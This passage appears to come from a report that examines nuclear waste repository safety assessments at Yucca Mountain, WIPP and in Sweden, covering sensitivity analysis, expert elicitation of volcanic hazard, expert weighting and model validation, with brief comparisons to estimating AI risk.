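In the other two techniques, analysts usually replaced the values with their ranks, from 1 for the lowest to 300 for the highest, so that a few extreme results wouldn't distort the analysis. A partial rank correlation measures how strongly the result rises or falls with one input after analysts remove the linear effects of the others. In a stepwise regression, analysts add inputs to a statistical model one at a time, starting with the most informative. After each addition they calculate R², the share of the variation in the ranked results that the model explains.

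For example, Sallaberry and colleagues looked at how many containers of commercial spent fuel would fail within a million years if no disruptive event occurred. A regression on a single input, which describes how corrosion depends on temperature, gave an R² of 0.91. Adding six more inputs raised the R² only to 0.96.

The early dose from earthquakes was also dominated by one input, the stress threshold above which the containers' outer walls can crack and let radioactive material out. The walls are made of Alloy 22, a corrosion-resistant nickel-based metal, and shaking can knock the containers about and leave permanent stress in it. The analysts were unsure of the threshold and assumed that it lay between 90% and 105% of the yield strength, the stress at which the metal begins to deform permanently.

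*Yucca Mountain 2008 Performance Assessment* (Helton and Sallaberry, 2011) reports that the stress threshold alone gave an R² of 0.88 for the dose from ground motion at 10,000 years, and that adding four more inputs raised it to 0.92. Lower thresholds gave higher doses. For the million-year period, the most important inputs were the stress threshold, the frequency of intrusions and the temperature dependence of corrosion.

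This helps a developer decide what to study next. It suggests that testing one alloy further would have reduced the early uncertainty more than measuring hundreds of other quantities.

### How the result compared with the limits

When DOE applied for a licence in June 2008, regulators had not settled the dose limit for the period after 10,000 years. They had proposed a limit of 350 millirem a year on the median dose. The final rule lowered the limit to 100 millirem and applied it to the mean. Helton and colleagues explain that the analysts knew the rule might change and had designed the assessment to calculate both the median and the mean.

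| Period after 10,000 years | Limit (millirem per year) | DOE's highest estimate up to a million years (millirem per year) | Estimate as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule, using the median | 350 | 0.96 | 0.3% |
| Final rule, using the mean | 100 | 2.0 | 2% |

The change made the test about seven times stricter for Yucca Mountain, partly because the limit was lower and partly because the test now used the mean dose instead of the median. The mean was about twice the median because a minority of samples had high doses. The estimate by the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) was still a fiftieth of the final limit. The mean dose for the first 10,000 years was also below its limit, which stayed at 15 millirem. DOE's public summary, *The Safety of a Repository at Yucca Mountain* (2008), described the doses as "a small fraction of the limits".

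The margin is large, but DOE averaged the 300 curves year by year and then took the highest point, which can be much lower than the average of the curves' individual peaks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten equally likely samples each had a peak of 100 millirem in a different century and no dose at other times. The mean would never exceed 10 millirem. Greater uncertainty about timing can therefore make a repository look safer by this measure, because spreading the peaks over more centuries lowers the highest mean dose.

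### Adding up the scenario classes

DOE obtained the total by adding the dose from ordinary processes to the extra dose from each kind of disruption:

D̄(t|**e**) ≈ D₀(t|**m**) + Σ D̄ₖ(t|**e**)

D₀ is the dose when nothing disrupts the repository. The sum covers six kinds of disruption: early failure of a container, early failure of the shield above it, volcanic intrusion, volcanic eruption, ground motion, and movement along a fault. Adding the doses is accurate only if the disruptions do not significantly alter one another's effects.

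Helton and colleagues give a practical reason for the assumption. Without it, analysts would need many non-overlapping classes and would find it hard to work out how many were enough.

The assumption is easier to defend for some pairs of events than for others. DOE assumed that an intrusion would destroy every container, so an earthquake in the same future could do little further damage. Adding the two doses would, if anything, count some of the waste twice.

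Earthquakes and corrosion are more likely to interact, because over a million years most containers will be exposed to both, and corrosion leaves less metal to withstand the shaking. DOE calculated the effects of ground motion and ordinary corrosion together for the million-year period instead of simply adding them. In the licence application, it also checked how combinations of scenario classes affect the total mean dose.

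Adding up separate AI hazards in this way would be harder to justify, since one could easily lead to another. For example, the theft of a powerful model could make later misuse more likely and more harmful.

### Uncertainties the calculation left out

Hansen and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about how often a disruptive event occurs tends to outweigh uncertainty about the dose it causes. This was true of intrusions, eruptions and early failures. Ground motion seemed to be an exception, since the stress threshold mattered most and no input related to earthquake frequency appeared in the sensitivity analysis.

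DOE had held the frequency constant, so it did not appear. Seismologists use a hazard curve to show how often earthquake shaking exceeds each level of strength. They had produced a range of plausible curves for Yucca Mountain, but DOE used only the mean curve.

Helton and Sallaberry later repeated the calculation for the first 20,000 years with an uncertain hazard curve. They took five curves from across the plausible range, gave the middle one a probability of 35% and the two outermost 10% each, and assigned one of the five to each of the original 300 samples. They left the other inputs unchanged.

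At 10,000 years, the stress threshold explained 61% of the variation, down from 88%, and the choice of hazard curve explained another 28%. The doses covered a wider range, with more very small values, but their mean was similar to the original.

The mean probably changed little because the expected dose from a rare event is roughly proportional to its frequency. Averaging the doses from all the curves therefore gives about the same result as calculating the dose from the average curve. This made DOE's shortcut reasonable for comparing the mean with a limit, but it was a poor guide to how uncertain the dose was or whether scientists should study the metal or the earthquakes next.

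DOE also fixed some other uncertain quantities. It used a single curve for the frequency of fault movements and did not vary the number of containers that a movement of a given size would damage. In the groundwater calculations, the climate changed at 10,000 years in every sample. Unlike the hazard curve, some of these choices may have changed the mean, because the dose may not be proportional to the quantity that was fixed.

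### Why not assume the worst?

Analysts can avoid much of this work by bounding. They choose a value for an uncertain input that they believe will overstate the dose, instead of giving the input a distribution. If the repository still meets the limit, they may not need to know the true value.

For example, thin layers of other rock run through the salt around the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, and minerals in them might slow escaping radioactive material. In the plant's 1996 assessment, analysts assumed that the minerals would not slow it at all. Even under this assumption, the layers didn't provide a significant route for releases, so there was no need for experiments to measure the effect. Swift adds that bounding can make an assessment simpler and increase public confidence in it, and many regulators encourage cautious assumptions.

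Analysts cannot always tell which value of an input is the cautious one to assume. A high flow of water through a repository can carry away more radioactive material, but Swift points out that it may also cool the repository and make the water less corrosive, so that the containers last longer. An analyst who assumed a high flow out of caution could therefore underestimate the dose. Sampling a range of flows avoids having to guess which flow is worse.

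Cautious assumptions also accumulate. If analysts set five independent inputs to values that each have only a 5% chance of being exceeded, the chance that all five are at least that bad is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. The calculated dose might then be far higher than any likely dose, and Swift warns that this could turn the public against a safe repository. Cautious assumptions can also hide the benefits of a better design. If analysts assume a component provides no protection, their results will be the same however well engineers build it.

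The NRC told DOE to consider the full range of reasonable values rather than only extreme ones. In practice, DOE did both. It gave hundreds of inputs a distribution, but it also assumed that an intrusion would destroy every container and that any ground motion strong enough to damage containers would damage all of them equally. The peak of 2.0 millirem is not a pure best estimate, because some of the assumptions behind it probably make it too high. Any hazard that DOE wrongly screened out would make it too low. The spread of the 300 curves does not measure either error.

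## Where do probabilities come from when there are no data?

One of the 392 uncertain inputs in the Yucca Mountain assessment was how often magma would break into the repository. Geologists have found no past intrusions in the block of rock that would hold the waste, so they could not estimate the rate by counting them. However, eight small volcanoes have formed within 50 kilometres of the site in the past 1.2 million years. The youngest, Lathrop Wells, erupted about 80,000 years ago. DOE asked ten earth scientists to turn the evidence into a probability distribution.

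Coppersmith and Perman (1996), in *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, reject the idea that expert judgment is a substitute for data. To estimate the rate of future eruptions from a map of old volcanoes, someone has to decide which volcanoes are relevant and how far back to look. Experts always make such decisions but often leave them unstated.

### How the 1996 study worked

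The organisers chose the ten panel members from more than 70 nominees, according to *Characterize Framework for Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2004), a report by DOE's main contractor, Bechtel SAIC. They wanted a balance of geologists, geochemists and geophysicists from different institutions. Most of the panel had not worked with the Yucca Mountain data before. One exception was Bruce Crowe of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who had been publishing hazard estimates for the site since 1982.

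According to *Update to the Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis, Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, the panel had about 15 years of field data, which it spent much of 1995 studying in four workshops and on two field trips. The organisers asked some people to argue for a particular theory, but every panel member also had to act as an "evaluator" and weigh all the theories, including other scientists'. Michael Sheridan, for example, presented his own method for predicting where volcanoes would form and then had to judge it against the alternatives.

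After training in expressing uncertainty as probabilities, each expert gave a two-day interview. The interviewers asked about the components of the probability of an intrusion, such as the number of past eruptions and the likely length of a future intrusion, whereas surveys on AI risk often simply ask for the probability of a catastrophe. The interviewers then wrote up each expert's reasoning for him to correct and sign. At the last workshop, the experts challenged one another's preliminary answers and learned which of their own assumptions affected the result most. They could then revise their answers, but they did not have to agree.

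### From a map of volcanoes to an annual frequency

The experts were estimating how often a dike, a sheet of magma that cuts through rock, would reach the repository. In its simplest form, the calculation is

ν = (N / T) × (1 / A) × a

Here N is the number of volcanic events in a region during the past T years, so N/T is the event rate. A is the area of the region, and 1/A is the spatial density, assuming the next event is equally likely anywhere in the region. The term a is the area in which an event would hit the repository. It is larger than the repository because a dike can start outside the repository and extend into it.

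All of these numbers are uncertain, except perhaps the size of the repository. Experts can disagree about the period, the region and even the number of events, since three volcanic cones of similar age might be three events or one. The experts recorded their uncertainty in a logic tree, a diagram in which each fork is an unsettled question and each branch is a possible answer with a probability. An event tree looks similar, but its branches represent possible events rather than possible answers.

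Coppersmith and Perman give an invented example. An expert assigns an 80% probability to the past 3.2 million years being the right period in which to count past events, and 20% to the past 10 million. He assigns 60% to a region of 10,000 square kilometres and 40% to one of 5,000. For each combination of period and region, he considers two equally likely counts. The repository has an effective area of 10 square kilometres.

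| Period (million years) | Region (km²) | Events | Probability of this path | Frequency (per billion years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 10,000 | 13 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24 | 4.1 |
| 3.2 | 10,000 | 12 | 0.24 | 3.8 |
| 3.2 | 5,000 | 11 | 0.16 | 6.9 |
| 3.2 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 20 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 15 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 16 | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 12 | 0.04 | 2.4 |

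Multiplying each frequency by its probability and adding the results gives a mean frequency of 4.4 per billion years, or 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The eight rows also form a probability distribution, which shows how much the estimate depends on choices the expert could not settle.

The real logic trees had thousands of branches, and most of the experts did not assume that events were equally likely everywhere. The general formula is

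ν(t) = ∬ λ(t) f(x, y) P(x, y) dx dy

where λ is the event rate, f is the spatial density at the point (x, y), and P is the probability that an event centred there would send a dike into the repository. Analysts evaluated this on a grid of one-kilometre squares and added up the results.

The choice of f mattered because most of the nearby volcanoes are in or near Crater Flat, a basin just west of Yucca Mountain. Some experts drew a boundary around the basin and assumed a much lower rate outside it. Others used a smoothing formula that spreads the influence of each old volcano over its surroundings, including the repository, and this usually gave a higher frequency.

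### What the ten experts concluded

Coppersmith and Perman report a separate distribution for each expert. DOE could exclude an event if its rate was below 10 per billion years, or 10⁻⁸ per year.

| Expert | Mean (per billion years) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Duffield | 1.6 | 0.087–4.3 |
| McBirney | 4.3 | 0.69–18 |
| Walker | 5.8 | 0.97–15 |
| Kuntz | 9.9 | 0.32–31 |
| Crowe | 11 | 0.74–35 |
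| Carlson | 14 | 1.0–45 |
| Fisher | 18 | 3.4–41 |
| Sheridan | 18 | 2.9–47 |
| Hackett | 30 | 5.6–78 |
| Thompson | 33 | 7.2–74 |
| All ten, equally weighted | 15 | 0.54–49 |

The combined mean was 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year, or about one chance in 6,700 over 10,000 years. DOE later changed the layout of the repository, and Bechtel SAIC recalculated the mean as 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. Some summaries give 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, with a range from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷.

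The highest mean was about 20 times the lowest, but disagreement among the experts accounted for only about a third of the total variance. The rest came from individual experts' uncertainty about their own answers. The largest source of that uncertainty was the difficulty of estimating a rate from so few eruptions.

The combined mean was close enough to the limit for the method of averaging to matter. Four experts' means were below the limit and six were above it. Thompson and Hackett together contributed 43% of the combined mean, and without them it would have been 10.3 per billion years, barely above the limit. A geometric mean of the ten individual means, which gives less influence to high values, would have been about 11 per billion years.

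Coppersmith and Perman tested whether a different panel would have reached a different result. They recalculated the distribution for every possible smaller group of the ten experts, and for 1,000 simulated panels drawn at random from the same ten. The mean changed little in groups of more than five, and they concluded that repeating the process would probably give a similar answer. But everyone on these panels had attended the same workshops and read the same reports, so the test could not reveal an error they shared or show how new evidence might change their minds.

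### Buried volcanoes and a second panel

The US Geological Survey gathered new evidence in 1999 by measuring the region's magnetic field from the air. Basalt, the rock these volcanoes produce, can distort the field even when buried under sediment. The survey found 20 to 24 distortions that might be caused by buried volcanoes.

The 1996 panel had allowed for some hidden volcanoes, with members typically raising the event rate by 10% to 50%. The location of the hidden volcanoes was a bigger concern than their number. Perry, Cogbill and colleagues explain in *Updating an Expert Elicitation in the Light of New Data* that young volcanoes buried east of Yucca Mountain could have raised the estimated frequency tenfold, because all the known ones were to the south and west. They predicted that the eastern distortions would turn out to be much older basalt.

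DOE commissioned a more detailed helicopter survey in 2004, which found 33 distortions, and then drilling to test the most important ones. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008) reports that most of the buried basalt was more than five million years old. The youngest buried group was about 3.9 million years old and lay 20 to 25 kilometres south of the mountain. There was no young basalt to the east, as Perry and colleagues had predicted.

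DOE also reconvened the expert panel and restarted the whole process. The results, completed in 2008, were as follows.

| | 5th percentile (per year) | 95th percentile (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 panel, adjusted for the new layout | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2008 update | about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 10⁻⁷ |

The mean rose slightly and the median fell slightly. Although the drilling had ruled out the most worrying possibility, the distribution became wider and its upper end nearly doubled. The experts had considered more theories about when and where volcanoes form, and more complicated shapes for the intrusions. The 1996 estimate of the mean held up well, but the 1996 distribution was probably too narrow, because the experts could not include theories they had not yet considered.

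*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* shows how detailed the new models were. One expert considered whether the region was still in a volcanic cycle that began 1.1 million years ago, in a lull between cycles, or due for a new cycle within the next million years. He also estimated how many cones an event would produce: one in 46% of cases, two in 18%, three in 27% and four in 9%. These percentages match counts of five, two, three and one among only eleven past events.

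The update is dated September 2008, three months after DOE applied for its licence, so the application relied on the 1996 panel. That panel had formally considered only the next 10,000 years, but DOE also used the panel's distribution for the million-year calculation. The 2008 panel assessed both periods.

### Was the true figure closer to one in a million?

Some scientists thought that the panel had greatly underestimated the hazard. Published arguments included satellite measurements suggesting that the Earth's crust was stretching unusually fast near the site, and a theory that unusually hot rock lay deep beneath it. Bechtel SAIC, which was DOE's contractor and so not a neutral judge, rejected both, citing later measurements of slow stretching and geochemical evidence against the hot rock.

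*Testing Claims About Volcanic Disruption of a Potential Geologic Repository* (Coleman, Marsh and Abramson, 2004) tests claims that dikes could enter the repository as often as 10⁻⁶ times a year. That rate is about 60 times the panel's mean and would raise the expected dose from intrusions by about the same factor. Coleman and Abramson worked for the NRC but wrote in a personal capacity.

They first noted that the repository's block of rock contains no dikes, which they found inconsistent with any frequency above about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year. A rough calculation shows why. Yucca Mountain consists mostly of volcanic ash more than 11 million years old. At a constant frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year, about 11 dikes should have cut through the block since then, and the chance of finding none is exp(−11), or about one in 60,000. At the panel's mean frequency, the chance of finding none is more than 80%.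 The absence of dikes is therefore strong evidence against the highest estimates but gives little reason to prefer the panel's estimate to a lower one.

Volcanic activity might have increased recently, so Coleman and colleagues also looked at shorter periods. Their model predicted that a frequency of 10⁻⁶ over the past million years would have produced at least 40 volcanoes in the region, but geologists know of only eight in the past 1.8 million years. The same frequency over the past 100,000 years would have produced at least four, but there has been only one.

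These results make a frequency of 10⁻⁶ very hard to defend. But Coleman and colleagues' estimate, 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ with an upper bound of 9.7 × 10⁻⁸, was more than three times the panel's mean. Its upper bound is close to the 95th percentile of the 2008 update.

### Rules for asking experts

The organisers in 1996 paid so much attention to procedure because earlier studies of earthquake hazard had shown that procedure could change the results. In the 1980s, two large projects assessed nuclear power plant sites in the central and eastern United States. One put its experts into teams that discussed the evidence in workshops and recorded their reasons. The other held no workshops, questioned experts individually, and did not record their reasons. Coppersmith and Perman report that differences in method like these had led to different hazard estimates.

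DOE, the NRC and the electricity industry responded by sponsoring the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The committee said that a study should aim to represent the range of views that the wider technical community would hold if its members had studied the same evidence, rather than to decide which expert is right. Later studies adopted this goal. SSHAC defined four levels of study, and analysts choose among them according to how complex, controversial and important the question is.

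- **Level 1.** One analyst or a small team reviews the literature and judges the range of reasonable views.
- **Level 2.** The analysts also contact the scientists behind the main theories and data.
- **Level 3.** The analysts bring those scientists together to debate in workshops.
- **Level 4.** A panel of experts evaluates the evidence, and a facilitator interviews the members and combines their distributions.

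The 2008 update was a Level 4 study. In *Development of Volcanic Hazard Analysis Methodologies for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, Coppersmith calls it the standard for volcanic hazard analysis. His judgement is not independent, since he led the 1996 study and had served on SSHAC with two other members of that study's organising team.

The NRC issued its own draft guidance in February 1996. It recommended considering a formal elicitation when data are not reasonably obtainable, when the uncertainty is large enough to affect compliance, or when several theories fit the evidence. It then set out nine steps:

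1. Define the objectives.
2. Select the experts.
3. Identify the issues and divide the problem into parts.
4. Give all the experts the same basic information.
5. Train them.
6. Elicit their judgments.
7. Give them feedback.
8. Combine the judgments.
9. Document the process.

Coppersmith and Perman say their study followed all nine, although the panel's workshops had ended before the draft appeared. DOE's analysts also used expert panels for other problems, including forecasts of future societies near the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant.

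Other procedures are cheaper and restrict how the experts interact. One is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually for two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to dominate, but experts may still move towards the group's average just because it is the average. Agreement after several rounds is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

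The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which the ecologist Mark Burgman and others developed, combines features of Delphi with open discussion. Experts first study the question and give private estimates. They then discuss their differences, mainly to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and revise their estimates in private. A coordinator combines the final answers mathematically, so the group does not have to reach a consensus. For each quantity, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, then their best estimate, and then how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. Giving the range first is meant to stop them from fixing on a single number too early.

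### Should every expert count equally?

The 1996 organisers planned from the start to give the ten experts equal weight. They argued that equal weights are appropriate if the organisers choose the experts carefully, give them the same evidence and let them challenge one another. They also set rules for removing an expert who did not do the work. SSHAC allowed a facilitator to use unequal weights if problems arose, but Coppersmith and Perman saw no need to do so.

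Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, argued that analysts should measure how good the experts are. In his method, often called the classical model, experts also answer "seed" questions from their own field. The analysts know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above the 95th percentile.

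Cooke scores accuracy by asking how likely an expert with accurate probabilities would be to miss this pattern by at least as much as the real expert did. For *n* questions, with sᵢ the observed share of answers in each of the four ranges and pᵢ the expected share, the score is approximately

C = P[χ²₃ ≥ 2n Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)]

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The analysts multiply C by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and use the product as the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff receive no weight.

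The following invented results for 20 seed questions show how sharply the accuracy score can separate experts.

| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pattern | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| A | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

If their ranges were equally narrow, A would receive about 90% of the weight, B about 10% and C almost none. The panel's combined estimate would then be mostly A's, because of how the three answered 20 questions.

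Studies using Cooke's method include seed questions, so researchers can check whether the weights improve the combined answer. Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 such studies in 2017. When they set and tested the weights on the same questions, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one study. But this test favours performance weights, as the decision analyst Robert Clemen had pointed out in 2008. Clemen removed one question at a time, set the weights using the rest and predicted the missing answer. He found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke replied that this test was biased the other way, because removing a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that question.

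Colson and Cooke therefore used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to test them, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights were more statistically accurate on the test questions. A regulator who is mainly worried about underestimating a hazard might reasonably prefer the wider, more accurate distribution that equal weights produce.

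Seed questions may also not resemble the question that matters. At Yucca Mountain, the organisers could have asked each expert, before the drilling results came in, how old the basalt under each magnetic distortion would be. The answers would have tested knowledge of the local geology and revealed overconfidence. But an expert who is good at dating buried rock may not be good at estimating how often a dike will hit a small area over the next million years, and nobody can check the second skill.

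The choice of weights could have decided whether volcanic intrusion stayed in the assessment. If only Duffield, McBirney, Walker and Kuntz had earned weight on the seed questions, an equal average of their means would have been 5.4 per billion years, which is below the limit, and DOE could have excluded intrusion as too improbable. If only Hackett and Thompson had earned weight, the mean would have been about 32, more than three times the limit.

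## Have repository assessments held up against new evidence?

Repository assessments can be judged by how much their estimates changed between versions, and by how well they held up when someone made an unexpected measurement or something went wrong at a working site. Nobody can compare them with what happens over the next million years. At Yucca Mountain, DOE's estimate of the volcanic hazard barely changed when a second panel reviewed it, but its estimate of the long-term dose from the whole repository fell by a factor of hundreds in less than a decade.

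### The shrinking dose at Yucca Mountain

DOE assessed the site before recommending it in 2002 and again for the 2008 licence application. The earlier figures below come from *Public Comments on the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Draft Revisions* (Kamps, 2005), written by an opponent of the repository, so the ratios are approximate.

| Peak dose within a million years (millirem per year) | Site recommendation, according to Kamps | Licence application, 2008 | Reduction |
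|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | about 600 | 2.0 | about 300-fold |
| Median | about 200 | 0.96 | about 200-fold |

The later mean was a fiftieth of the final limit of 100 millirem, but the earlier one was six times the limit.

Even on the earlier figures, the site would have met the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) first proposed limit of 350 millirem for the median dose. Kamps accused the agency of choosing the median to keep the site licensable. EPA (2008) said it had wanted a measure that a few extreme simulations would not distort.

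Most of the redesign came too early for better engineering to explain the fall in the dose. EPA's *Public-Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001) traces the design back to 1988, when DOE planned to use small, thin-walled canisters. It expected the rock to provide most of the protection, because groundwater would take tens of thousands of years to travel through it. By 2001, DOE was relying mainly on large, multi-walled containers under metal drip shields. It could have spent more time testing the rock, but it leaned towards stronger engineering, partly because even extensive tests might not have settled some of the questions. The site-recommendation assessment already included the containers and drip shields, so they cannot account for the later fall.

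Longer-lasting containers in the models are a more likely cause. EPA considered container failure the main influence on the size and timing of the peak dose. According to Kamps, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) had earlier predicted doses of 200 to 300 millirem after 200,000 to 300,000 years. In its 2008 assessment, DOE put the peak of the median dose at about 800,000 years. One would expect this delay if analysts had come to believe that the metal corrodes more slowly.

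The estimated dose also fell because EPA told DOE to use newer factors for converting an intake of radioactive material into a dose. For neptunium-237, which dominated the long-term dose in the earlier assessment, the newer factor for swallowed material is about a tenth of the old one. That could explain roughly a tenfold reduction without any change in the amount of neptunium reaching wells. The remaining factor of about 30 would have to come from the models of the containers, the waste and the rock, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

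The leading hazard also changed. In 2001, EPA attributed the entire dose in the first 10,000 years to volcanic activity, but in the 2008 assessment most of it came from earthquakes.

These revisions were much larger than the uncertainty that DOE reported in 2008. The highest dose in the 2008 assessment was about 40 millirem, a fifth of the earlier median. Even if the new conversion factors had cut the earlier median to 20 millirem, it would still have been above the 2008 assessment's 95th percentile of 9.1 millirem. The 95th percentile was highest in the last year of the calculation, so it might have kept rising after a million years.

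The fall in the estimate is reassuring if the later models are better, and they did use more data. But an equally large upward revision would eliminate the fiftyfold margin. Early estimates of catastrophic AI risk could change at least as much, because the models used to make them are newer and constrained by less data.

### Chlorine-36 and fast-moving water

In the mid-1990s, June Fabryka-Martin and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory collected rock from a tunnel about 300 metres below the surface of Yucca Mountain. Some samples, mostly from near faults, contained unusually high proportions of chlorine-36. Cosmic rays produce a little of this radioactive isotope, but American nuclear tests in the Pacific in the 1950s produced far more by irradiating the chlorine in seawater. The chlorine-36 from the tests spread through the atmosphere and fell with the rain.

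If the chlorine in the samples came from those tests, some water had reached the depth of the repository in about 40 years. A small share of the water could have run down connected fractures while most of it moved far more slowly through the pores of the rock. Still, the result seriously challenged the view that the mountain was dry and that water took thousands of years to descend through it, and DOE's modellers had to represent fast flow through fractures.

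The US Geological Survey and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory then tried to reproduce the result with new samples from the same fault zones, but did not find the bomb-test signal. Los Alamos stood by its measurements. *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2006) did not resolve the discrepancy.

This was a partial success for the assessment. Analysts changed the model when evidence made the site look worse, and they kept the change when that evidence came into doubt. But they had worked on the site for well over a decade before they took fast flow seriously, and they did so only after a tunnel through the mountain provided evidence of it.

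### The burst drum at WIPP

WIPP, the repository in New Mexico, has taken waste since 1999. On 14 February 2014, a drum burst in one of its underground rooms. Workers at Los Alamos had packed it with nitrate salts and wheat-based cat litter as an absorbent. Nitrates can react with organic material, and the mixture heated up until the drum failed.

The ventilation system switched to filters when a monitor detected radiation, but a small amount of plutonium and americium leaked past them to the surface. About 20 workers received low doses. WIPP did not accept waste again until 2017. DOE's accident investigators concluded in *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2015) that the accident was preventable.

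The accident provides very little evidence for or against WIPP's 10,000-year assessment. Analysts expect the salt to isolate the waste after closure and do not rely on the drums. The drum burst in an open, ventilated room, before the salt had closed around it.

The accident at WIPP is a bigger problem for the assumption that people will follow the plan. A safety case describes the waste that the operator intends to bury, but the packers had put something else in the WIPP drum. DOE relied on management systems when it excluded poor quality control from its assessment of Yucca Mountain. WIPP had similar systems, and they did not prevent a serious failure within 15 years of its opening.

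### Does copper corrode without oxygen?

Swedish and Finnish engineers plan to seal spent fuel in copper canisters with walls about five centimetres thick. To last a million years, a wall must lose less than 50 nanometres a year on average, or about half a millimetre in 10,000 years. The engineers chose copper because standard chemistry predicts it hardly reacts with pure water once the oxygen has gone. Sulphide in the groundwater can corrode it, but the surrounding clay should let very little sulphide through.

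Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion scientist at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported in 1986 that copper was producing hydrogen in oxygen-free water, a sign that it was corroding. In *Corrosion of Copper by Water* (2007), Peter Szakálos, Hultquist and Gunnar Wikmark presented further measurements. If the reaction continued at a significant rate, the copper canisters could fail much earlier than planned.

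In later experiments, some researchers also detected hydrogen, but a group at Uppsala University that carefully cleaned its copper and equipment found no sign of continuing corrosion. The tests were difficult because the amounts of hydrogen were tiny and could have come from the metal or the apparatus.

In January 2018, Sweden's radiation safety regulator recommended approving the repository. On the same day, the Land and Environment Court advised the government not to approve it without more evidence about the canisters, including how sulphide might cause pits and cracks in the copper. The developer submitted further studies in 2019, and the government approved the repository in 2022.

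Most of the evidence now favours the developer on corrosion by pure water. The dispute lasted more than 30 years, even though it concerned a simple metal that chemists can study in a laboratory. The dispute mattered so much because the Swedish design depends heavily on the canister, since granite contains fractures that carry water.

### Can anyone validate such a model?

Some earth scientists think the problem is more general than individual surprises. In *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, Leonard Konikow and John Bredehoeft (1992) treat a model as a scientific hypothesis, which observations can show to be wrong but can never prove right. One of their cases was the bedded salt of New Mexico, the kind of rock that holds WIPP.

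Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz extended the argument in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). A mathematician can prove a theorem because the axioms are fixed, but natural systems are open, which means that a modeller never knows all the conditions that affect them and has to fill the gaps with assumptions. When such a model matches the data, two errors may have cancelled out, or a different model might match equally well.

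Groundwater provides a simple example. Darcy's law relates the flow of water through rock, *q*, to the rock's conductivity, *K*, and the slope of the water table, *i*:

q = K × i

Suppose one modeller assumes twice as much flow as another, and rock that conducts water twice as well. Both predict the same slope in water levels, so both match the levels measured in wells. But if they assume the same porosity, the first predicts that contamination will travel twice as fast. More measurements of water levels would not show who was right, but measurements of something else, such as the age of the water, might. This is why chlorine-36 was so informative.

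Oreskes and her co-authors thought that agreement with observations could support a model to some degree, and that models were most useful for challenging existing ideas and showing where to collect more data. But they objected to telling the public that a model had been "validated", which suggests that its predictions are reliable.

In *The conceptualization model problem—surprise* (2005), Bredehoeft later estimated from limited data that the basic picture behind a groundwater model turns out to be wrong in 20% to 30% of model analyses. Sampling hundreds of input values does not protect against this kind of error.

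### What else supports a safety case

Defenders of repository assessment accept much of this. The U.S. Department of Energy acknowledged that there was "no real way to test directly" whether events would unfold as its models predicted. In *Final thoughts*, Ewing and Grambow (2025) write that dose calculations "are not predictions" and that even researchers in the field have little confidence in their realism. They think analysts can still be confident that the real dose will be no higher than the calculated one, which is enough for a regulator. They also rely on other parts of the safety case, especially evidence from nature and the use of several barriers.

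Natural analogues are places where a process similar to one in a repository has been running for a very long time. At Oklo in Gabon, uranium deposits sustained nuclear chain reactions about two billion years ago, and scientists can see how far the reaction products have moved since. For Yucca Mountain, DOE cited a uranium deposit at Peña Blanca in Mexico, in similar rock and climate, where radioactive material had moved only a few metres along major fractures over millions of years.

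DOE also cited the 30,000-year-old paintings in Chauvet Cave in France. They have survived even though the region gets more than three times as much rain as Yucca Mountain and their pigments would not have withstood much running water. DOE took their survival as evidence that water tends to flow around underground openings instead of dripping into them.

Surviving cave paintings are weaker evidence than they seem, because any in wetter caves may have washed away. The same bias affects ore deposits, since geologists can't study one that has dissolved. Analogues are most convincing when scientists choose the site before they know the result, or can explain why material escaped at one place and stayed at another. They also have to resemble the part of the repository being assessed. Native copper has survived in rock for many millions of years, but there are no ancient samples of Alloy 22, the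 modern metal that protects the waste in the Yucca Mountain design.

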